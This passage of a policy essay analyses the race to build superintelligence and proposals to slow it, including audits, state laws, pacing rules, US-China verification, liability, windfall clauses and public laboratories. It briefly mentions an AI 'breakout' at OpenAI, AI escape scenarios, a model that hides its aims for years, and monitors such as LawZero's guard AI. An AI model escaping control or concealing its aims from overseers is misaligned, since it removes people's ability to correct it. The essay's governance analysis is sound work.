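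### Racing against an opponent who is not racing

Belfield sees a pattern in these cases. Well-meaning experts come to believe that a ruthless opponent is about to gain a decisive weapon. They call for an all-out effort to build it first and help carry it out. The opponent turns out not to be making an all-out effort, and the main result is that a dangerous technology arrives sooner. Belfield fears that people who worry about AI safety will do the same if they become convinced that China is about to win. He advises them to find out whether the opponent is really making an all-out effort, to be wary when someone insists on secrecy, and to remember that they can refuse to take part.

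His other main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked in the late 1950s at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. Secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the danger and did not join RAND's pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty.

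The "missile gap" is good evidence that clever, informed people can be badly wrong about a rival. Their mistake was partly excusable, because the Soviet Union had tested its long-range missile first and its leader, Khrushchev, boasted of turning missiles out "like sausages". The episode is weaker evidence that the mistake caused the race. Belfield thinks the scare brought the American build-up forward by about five years, but the government had given long-range missiles top priority in 1955, two years before the scare. The United States also kept building after the truth came out, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

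The missile gap also involved financial motives. The Air Force, which would control the new missiles, produced alarming estimates, while officials sidelined doubts from the Army and Navy. Manufacturers stood to win large contracts. The Manhattan Project is a better example of a race without profit.

One reader of Belfield's essay objected that he had concentrated on cases that fit his argument, and that Americans had also underestimated rivals. For example, they expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake is more common. Another reader thought he was judging with hindsight, since even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb was a good reason to start in 1939. Belfield agrees that starting was defensible. The clearer failures came later, when the Americans didn't find out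 in 1942 that Germany had given up, and when they carried on after finding out in 1944.

### The United States and China

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent argued against pausing on the grounds that China won't pause. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he also said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China comes out on top. If he is right on both points, a long pause by the United States alone would be reckless, but a short one might not be. IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* reports that in May he had described China as "trailing substantially", and a country with a large lead can use part of it to work on safety and still be ahead.

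Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point in 2024 when he argued that the United States should race to build a healthy lead, then use some of it to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question this plan in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that it assumes China would not attack before the United States had won and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety.

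The paper's three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. A race makes war more likely because neither side can easily tell who is ahead, and a government that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might strike rather than wait. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for such a conflict. A race also makes AI harder to control because it leaves less time for alignment research and discourages rivals from sharing it.

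It is not clear that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find that its public statements and actions do not obviously suggest it is. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China and the United States should promote AI's development and governance together (观察者网, *美财长大放厥词*, 2026).

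Such statements are easy to make, and a secret programme would look much the same from outside. American satellites could photograph missile sites, but they can't measure AI capabilities. Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking where computing power goes. Without that kind of evidence, the public can't know enough to justify either Bessent's confidence or the opposite view. The most worrying possibility may be that China isn't racing yet but will start because it believes the United States is racing.

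The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they have agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, and that Treasury Secretary Bessent expects them to share methods for testing advanced models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

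Profit affects this rivalry in two opposite ways. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for competitive policies comes from technology companies, some of which may exaggerate the Chinese threat. But the United States has also allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which profits Nvidia and helps the supposed rival. Without commercial interests, Washington might hear fewer warnings about China, but it might also allow fewer chip sales.

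### Fame, self-trust and disbelief

Häggström considers why the leaders of AI companies take risks that he thinks nobody should take. He rules out ignorance, because they have talked about the danger for years. He thinks four other explanations all play a part. Only one of them, commercial pressure, depends directly on profit. The other three are the belief that someone else would do it anyway, the belief that their own company ought to be first, and a macho confidence that they can handle the problem.

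The industry's history is good evidence for the second explanation. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group added another competitor to the race because it trusted itself more than the people already in it, which is the "saviour premium" in Tan's model.

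Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that incentive-based explanations are "somewhat overdoing things" and that ordinary self-deception matters more. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they grant that explanations based on incentives contain some truth. A researcher who leaves OpenAI gives up a very large salary and a chance of fame, and barely changes what happens to the world. Elon Musk, who had long warned about AI, said in 2025 that it would happen with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

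Yudkowsky and Soares point out that inventors have often harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. AI researchers have also grown used to dangers that would horrify other engineers. Bridge builders aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many of these researchers don't fully believe what they say. Talking about the end of the world made founders sound visionary and attracted funding, but it didn't require them to imagine their own friends dead.

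Selection may matter too. People who took the danger completely seriously in 2015 did not start AI companies, so those who did were unusually good at persuading themselves that things would turn out well. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that fear of China is the real motive, because the founders of OpenAI didn't give that reason at the time.

All of this is guesswork about other people's minds, as Häggström, Yudkowsky and Soares admit. It also leaves room for incentives, since investors prefer confident founders and so optimists are more likely to get the money for a data centre. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples shows how habit and incentives can work together. For more than twenty years, anaesthetists accepted a death rate about a hundred times higher than today's because they had become used to it and it seemed low compared with the rest of surgery. Then the rising cost of malpractice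 insurance helped push them to adopt simple monitoring standards, and the rate fell sharply.

### What would be left without profit

A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at 0.4% of GDP, would cost the United States roughly $125 billion a year today. Anthropic alone has committed about $800 billion to computing power, presumably over many years. Investors are paying for something comparable to a wartime emergency programme, and nobody has to convince a president that an enemy is ahead. Without them, governments would have to pay. Frightened governments have done so before, but Germany in 1942 and Nixon in 1969 chose not to compete when a weapon seemed unlikely to be worth the cost.

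In calm times, an AI race without profit would probably be slower and have fewer competitors. Curiosity, fame and self-trust would still attract researchers, but researchers with only those motives couldn't buy many chips. But during an intelligence explosion, if a rival's lead could become decisive within months, governments would have the same reason to panic that Szilard had in 1939, and removing profit might make little difference to the speed of the race. Good evidence about China's programme would be especially valuable at that point, because a government that knew its rival was not racing would have much less reason to race.

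## Can the incentives be changed while research stays private?

For now, private companies set most of the pace of AI research, though a frightened government might race even if nobody could profit. Governments could leave these companies private and still change what they gain from speed. Audits can make companies put more effort into safety, and pacing rules limit how fast they go. Liability makes them pay for more of the harm they cause, and profit-sharing makes winning less valuable to them. So far, the United States has mostly chosen audits.

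### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of five AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls that each company should set up. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met Trump's AI task force on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

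| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
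| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies don't have to publish the results either.

A company that passes every audit still gains as much as before from arriving first, so Gan predicts that the accord will reduce some of the risk without slowing the race. Suppose audits made safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would speed up, as they do in the model when their safety budgets grow. Capability research would rise from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would be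 66%. The extra speed would cancel only about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

Gan's model doesn't include the controls themselves, which could matter a great deal. A working alarm might have stopped OpenAI's July breakout however fast the company was moving. Auditors could also help rivals agree to slow down, since rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain each other only if neither can race unnoticed for long. The accord would help in this way only if rivals learned what the auditors found.

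A more serious objection is that each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. A government could assign AI auditors in the same way, although few people are qualified and many of them have ties to the companies.

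### State laws

Three states have gone further than the accord by making some duties compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the one in Illinois.

| | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
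| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which would pose much of the danger during an intelligence explosion. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see from internal use.

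The fines are tiny. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine that size would hardly deter a company that expected to gain from breaking the law. But lying in a required report is illegal, while abandoning a voluntary framework usually isn't. Employees who report a violation have legal protection, and prosecutors, journalists and investors can check what the companies report. None of the three laws limits speed, however, so Gan's prediction about the accord applies to them as well.

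### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the breakout, employees of the frontier companies warned in a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

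The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included senior executives such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 names. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who had long favoured moving fast, said around the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

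IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies, some of which would delay new medicines and economic growth. It proposes a conditional version, in which the government would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or useful products. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could accept this rule, because it would take effect only if a company crossed a threshold. The difficulty is choosing thresholds that a company would cross before the danger is acute and couldn't easily hide crossing.

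### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, responded to the letter within about a week. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the federal government, starting with the simplest.

1. **A pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They could still earn money, but they could not train new models.
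2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, at least 70% would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities.
3. **Older models for research.** Companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger of each company's work, and the company would have to keep it below a fixed level, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

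The hardest part of the second option is telling safety research from capability research, because much work is both. The group proposes making companies publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used its safety allowance to make models more capable would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with every rival. The same public-good problem that normally discourages safety research would therefore discourage cheating. Researchers might leave their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the group suggests starting with a minimum of 5% and raising it if the system works.

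Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what the second option could achieve. If every company devoted only 5% of its computing power to capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety work would also improve capabilities about as much as devoting another 5% to capability research. That would make the effective share 10%, at which Gan's model gives a 52% chance of catastrophe. Both of these estimates assume that companies devote 5% to safety, so a minimum of 25% should reduce the risk further.

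Under the third option, customers would get a new model before the company's own researchers, which reverses the usual order. If a company finished training a model in January, it could sell the model in February, but its researchers could not use it until October. Customers would have months to find faults before the model helped to build its successor. The rule would also have the most effect when AI was improving fastest, so people who don't expect an intelligence explosion would have less reason to oppose it. One problem is that developers keep adjusting their models, which makes it hard to say when training ends.

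The AI Futures Project considers a well-run limit on risk the best of the four, because it would reward anything that made research safer. A company could keep moving quickly by switching to a design that was easier to monitor. Fixed shares of computing power would provide most of their extra time early on, when the systems are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. But a risk limit depends on estimates that nobody knows how to make well. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. An auditor can check a share of computing power much more objectively.

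A limit of 1% a month is also far from strict. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

That is close to the 40% the group thinks the United States could achieve without losing its lead. If the rule itself stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a 60% chance, so the limit would have to fall as the takeoff got longer. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A limit of 1% a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the failure would affect everyone.

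Many people's main objection to slowing down is that China would win. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. The United States could use that year to move more slowly, then speed up again if China came close. Slower progress would also give American companies time to improve their security against Chinese theft. The case for slowing down depends heavily on the one-year estimate, and a government would have to notice that the lead was disappearing while it could still respond.

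The law is a more immediate obstacle. The group says the US government could impose pacing today. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's website replied that no federal statute mentions limits on training or on how companies divide their computing power, and that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, for example after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both can be right, since Congress acts fastest after a disaster, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to act afterwards. Drafting the law beforehand would save some time.

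Auditors would also need a legal right of access. METR has had the kind of access at Anthropic that the proposals require, but Anthropic can withdraw it. A company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on its business, then shut the auditors out when an audit was about to stop a training run. Bank examiners don't need a bank's permission to inspect it, and a pacing law could give AI auditors the same power.

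### Plan A

American rules alone could delay superintelligence by about a year. The AI Futures Project's larger proposal, *AI 2040*, published in July, describes a US-Chinese agreement that delays it from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict that it will happen. Private companies would still do the research, but both governments would cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work on alignment.

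Neither government would have to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how each side would check:

- Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, so inspectors at those companies could follow every new chip to a licensed data centre.
- Sales records and the enormous power consumption of large data centres would reveal where existing chips are. The planners expect to find 98.5% of them.
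- Each country would send auditors to the other's data centres and install equipment that shows what the chips are doing. The equipment would take one or two years to develop.

The group estimates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. It would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Companies would also have to publish nearly all their research, but not their models. In Gan's model, full and immediate publication is enough to end a race.

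The plan's greatest weakness may be what happens if the agreement breaks down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. If companies kept building data centres during the agreement, a new race could start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go much faster than the old one. Plan A proposes that data centres built after the deal be destroyed if it collapses. That threat might hold the agreement together, but a government that no longer trusted its rival would be under great pressure to keep its chips.

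The planners give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to Russian roulette, but he still prefers the plan to the alternatives. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because an agreement with China would take longer. Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than Congress. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

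### Liability and insurance

If courts made companies pay for all the harm they caused, a company could choose its own speed and precautions, and no regulator would have to understand its research. This would not work when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. The $200 billion company in the earlier example would spend at most $2 billion to make a $2 trillion accident one percentage point less likely, even though that would reduce the expected harm by $20 billion.

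Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap. Suppose the law required the company to carry $500 billion of insurance. The precaution would lower the insurer's expected payout by $5 billion, so a well-informed insurer could cut the premium by that much. The precaution also protects $2 billion of the company's own money, so it would now be worth $7 billion to the company. If the precaution cost $5 billion, the company would have refused it before but would now gain by taking it.

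Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the benefit of insurance outweighs this carelessness. Insurance has the most potential to reduce harm where companies can't pay for the damage they might do, where competition pushes them to take risks, or where their managers are too optimistic. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. An insurer gains nothing from winning the AI race, so it has less reason to fool itself about the risks.

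Whether the insurer makes the company safer then depends on what it can observe and who owns it. If it can't tell a careful company from a careless one, it will charge both the same and neither will improve. If several insurers compete for a few enormous customers, they may win business by asking fewer questions. A company could also insure itself through a subsidiary it owns, which would leave its incentives unchanged. Trout therefore suggests a legal requirement to buy insurance that focuses on catastrophes, bans such subsidiaries and encourages a specialised insurer. This could be a mutual, which its customers own jointly. Each AI company would then lose money if another had an accident, so it would have a reason to insist on inspecting its rivals.

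No insurer could pay for a catastrophe. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total, so even the $500 billion in the example would be hard to cover, and if everyone died there would be nobody to compensate. Insurance could still help indirectly, because precautions against a $50 billion accident, such as better monitoring, may also prevent a much worse one. It would help least with a model that behaves well for years while hiding its aims, because insurers would have no small accidents to learn from.

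Courts could instead charge companies for disasters that nearly happened. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes extra damages when a company causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse. Suppose one kind of AI escape usually causes $100 million of damage but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 trillion. The expected harm of each escape is about $20.1 billion, and a court that charged only for the actual damage would usually collect about 0.5% of that. Extra damages would make the company pay for the risk before a catastrophe left it unable to pay. But a judge would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and experts would disagree about whether it was one in a thousand or one in a million.

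### Giving away extreme profits

A company has less reason to race if winning is worth less. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. The promise costs almost nothing today, because no company is close to earning that much.

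Here is an example with invented rates. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company gives away nothing from its first $120 billion of annual profit (0.1% of world output), 10% of any profit between that and $1.2 trillion, and half of everything above. If it won the race and earned $3 trillion in a year, it would owe

10% × $1,080 billion + 50% × $1,800 billion = $1,008 billion,

or about a third of its profit. A company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing.

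As a rough estimate from Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 49% if all three companies gave away two-thirds of the prize. A clause that took one-third, as in the example, would lower it to about 65%, judging from nearby results in the same model. The clause slows the companies only because it takes more from the winner. A tax that took the same share of everything they own would not slow them at all, because the prize would be just as large relative to what each company keeps if it loses.

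Companies might abandon the promise once it becomes expensive. OpenAI's profit caps were the closest thing to a windfall clause that any frontier company has had, and OpenAI removed them in 2025, long before its profits came near them. A company could also avoid paying by spending its profits on more chips or moving them to another business. A binding contract with an outside body that could sue would be harder to escape than a company's own rules, and a law would be harder still. The clause would also have to cover every serious competitor, because a company that refused to sign would have more to gain from winning the race than the others. It would do little to slow people who mainly want power or a place in history.

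### Are competitors allowed to slow down together?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, for instance by fixing prices or holding back products. A company can pause on its own, but two companies that agree to pause may be breaking the law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

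On 18 September 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued the four companies, arguing that their leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and several executives expressing the same opinion is weak evidence of one. Even so, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown with each other. Altman is right that each company can do a great deal alone, such as improving its monitoring or publishing its safety research. But a company can't get a rival's promise to slow down without talking to it, and in the race models that promise makes the largest difference.

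Such talks deserve suspicion because the common rule in Gan's model, the research speed that maximises the companies' combined profits, is also what a cartel would choose. The rule makes everyone safer in the model because slower research happens to be less dangerous. Real companies could use safety as an excuse to delay expensive new models and keep charging for old ones. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

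The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that they may share test results and warn each other about incidents, as long as they don't discuss prices or release dates. This wouldn't be a big change, because regulators already weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. However, guidance doesn't stop customers from suing, and it is unlikely to cover a promise to train models more slowly. A law limiting how fast companies train models would avoid the problem, because they could obey it without making an agreement with their rivals.

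## Could a public or nonprofit laboratory do advanced AI research more safely?

Rules and liability restrain companies, but those companies would still gain from going faster. A laboratory with no shareholders and nothing to sell might have less reason to hurry. Many proposals for such a laboratory use the name "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva where governments share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. But these plans differ widely, and most would let the race continue or add another competitor to it.

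### What made CERN work

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty in 1954. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* reports that Cairne, a European association of AI laboratories, thinks the treaty was one of the main reasons for CERN's success, because it gave the laboratory political legitimacy and a stable income. Only governments fund CERN, which protects its decisions from private interests. Each member country sends a scientific delegate and a political delegate to the governing council. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

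CERN has no product to sell. When its staff invented the World Wide Web, it gave the software away. Its physicists still compete for credit, but CERN uses that competition to check results. Two teams with different detectors searched separately for the Higgs boson, and each could check the other's result before CERN announced the discovery in 2012.

Seifert, who calls the account a patchwork of inferences, counts almost four and a half years from the public proposal in December 1949 to the treaty's full ratification. Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who wanted science free of military secrecy, spent much of that time persuading governments. According to Seifert, American officials helped partly because a shared laboratory without test reactors would draw European physicists away from nuclear weapons.

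CERN's founders left out the part of nuclear physics that governments feared, but a frontier AI laboratory couldn't do the same because it would build the systems that governments fear most.

### Four plans with one name

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the CERN for AI label. The proposals ask for at least four different things:

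- **A counterweight to companies.** Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the German nonprofit LAION, told Sifted that governments should pay for an AI supercomputer so that citizens and researchers could keep pace.
- **A safety institute.** It would test companies' models or do safety research on them. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe an "AI Safety Project" that would give researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models.
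- **A European competitor.** It would reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese AI.
- **A single joint project.** Companies and governments would build the most advanced models together.

Competitors race because there is a reward for arriving first. The first and third plans leave that reward in place and help someone else pursue it. A safety institute could make every competitor less dangerous, but each would still gain by going faster. Only a joint project could remove the reward, because its members could agree in advance how to share whatever they built. Even then, the race would end only if companies and countries outside the project also stopped trying to get there first.

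### A European competitor

*CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, is one of the most detailed plans for a public laboratory. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argue that Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies by using the same methods. Those companies mostly copy each other, so a public laboratory could do more good by pursuing several neglected approaches to trustworthy AI at once.

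CFG's *Building CERN for AI* divides the work into two tracks. On the first, programme directors would fund teams at universities and companies, as the American defence research agency ARPA did when it paid for the forerunner of the internet. On the second, in-house teams would do work that is too sensitive to share or needs years of close collaboration. Member countries would have ultimate control. Two independent boards of experts would review whether the work fitted the mission and how the laboratory scaled up and deployed its systems.

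At least a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff budget would go to foundational research, such as working out what happens inside a model. In a separate paper, CFG puts the AI industry's spending on safety at about 2% of its research budget. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some foundational research, such as making models reason more reliably, would also make them more capable.

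Juijn and colleagues estimated the costs for 2025 to 2028:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| **Total** | **€31.5 billion** |

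The plan allows for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, which CFG compares to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. The annual average is roughly eight times what CERN's members pay each year.

Juijn and colleagues meant this sum to make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026, but those companies now spend far more. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss for the second quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $19 billion. At that rate, CFG's three-year budget of about $36 billion would last less than six months, and three years would cost around €200 billion. A public laboratory could spend less because it wouldn't have to serve hundreds of millions of users, but even half that amount would be three times CFG's budget.

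The plan would also put the laboratory under some of the commercial pressure that CERN avoids. The laboratory would accept money from companies, license its technology and rent out spare computing power, and CFG wants it to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one". Politicians who funded it on those terms would probably judge it by how far it lagged behind OpenAI. NASA's history suggests that this kind of pressure can undermine safety even at an organisation without shareholders.

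### Getting companies and states to join

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a joint project that would start small and eventually become the leading developer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, divides the plan into four steps:

1. Design chips and data centres that are secure enough to prevent theft and tampering.
2. Pool safety research, let companies test each other's models, and agree on how much risk is acceptable.
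3. Combine computing power, staff and secret methods to take AI well beyond human level.
4. Share the results, for instance through remote access to the best model and copies of weaker ones.

A project that pooled everyone's best methods before it was secure would be an attractive target for thieves. If the project were far ahead of everyone else, it could stop to let its safety research catch up without losing its lead.

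Brundage lists several selfish reasons for companies and governments to take part. Joining might save companies from harsh regulation or nationalisation, some would earn money by supplying chips, power or buildings, and their leaders would gain prestige. Governments could spend less on competing with each other and would face less danger from a rival's military AI. Poorer countries would get access to technology they might otherwise lack.

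Companies could commit computing power to a joint project gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Companies and countries could also sign pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed. Such pledges seem more promising, because a company that gives 1% to a joint project can still race with the other 99%. Gradual contributions would therefore do little to slow the race until the project had most of the computing power.

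At least one leader of a frontier company likes the idea in principle. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other major company agreed, and that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating "in a scientific way" as AGI approached (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

Voting would be difficult because a country with a secret AI programme could join the project and vote to slow it down while its own programme caught up. Brundage suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no stake beyond wanting humanity to do well.

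Brundage does not settle who may sell the results, which is an even harder problem. The companies would keep competing inside the project if each could sell whatever it had invented, whereas no company would gain by finishing its part first if the members fixed their shares beforehand.

The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Brundage concedes that a CERN for AI might fail in the same way but sees two differences. Private companies developed AI, so no army has to give up a weapon it already owns, and the most advanced chips depend on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make. The first difference is shrinking as armed forces adopt AI, and the second will last only until China can make such machines itself.

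### One laboratory and no others

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) propose giving a single institution a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI research. Its member states would ban everyone else from training general-purpose models above a certain scale. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans. The consortium would work under tight security, put safety first and share the benefits among its members.

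Gan's race model shows why a monopoly might be safer. In its main scenario, racing companies accept a month's delay only if it reduces the danger by at least 8.3%. A single developer would accept the same delay for a 0.25% reduction, as would companies bound by a common rule. This is because a monopolist has no competitors to beat and bears all the losses that competitors would otherwise impose on each other.

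This assumes that the ban works and that the monopolist is sensible. If the monopolist made a mistake, no independent laboratory would have the models or the experience to notice. Having two teams check each other, as CERN does, might help if they didn't start racing. Whoever took control of the consortium could also become far more powerful than any company is today. Brundage's joint project raises the same worry. Brundage would separate where the technology is located from who makes decisions about it, and require wide agreement for the most important decisions.

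Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous capability research without setting up a joint laboratory. This agreement would need much the same enforcement as MAGIC, but governments wouldn't have to decide who runs the only laboratory allowed to continue. But a government that badly wants the benefits of advanced AI has more reason to stay in an agreement that promises it a share.

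### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a "Scientist AI". This system would try to explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without having goals of its own. Companies, by contrast, mostly build agents, which pursue goals by taking actions.

The Scientist AI's most immediate use would be as a guard. If a company's agent asked to run some code, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the code would cause serious harm and block it if that probability exceeded a limit set by people. Because the guard would have no aims, it should have no reason to help the agent deceive anyone.

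LawZero's design has two difficulties. The guard has to understand the agent's plans, so it may need to be about as capable as the agent. Somebody could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers, so the design still needs rules about who may use the system and how.

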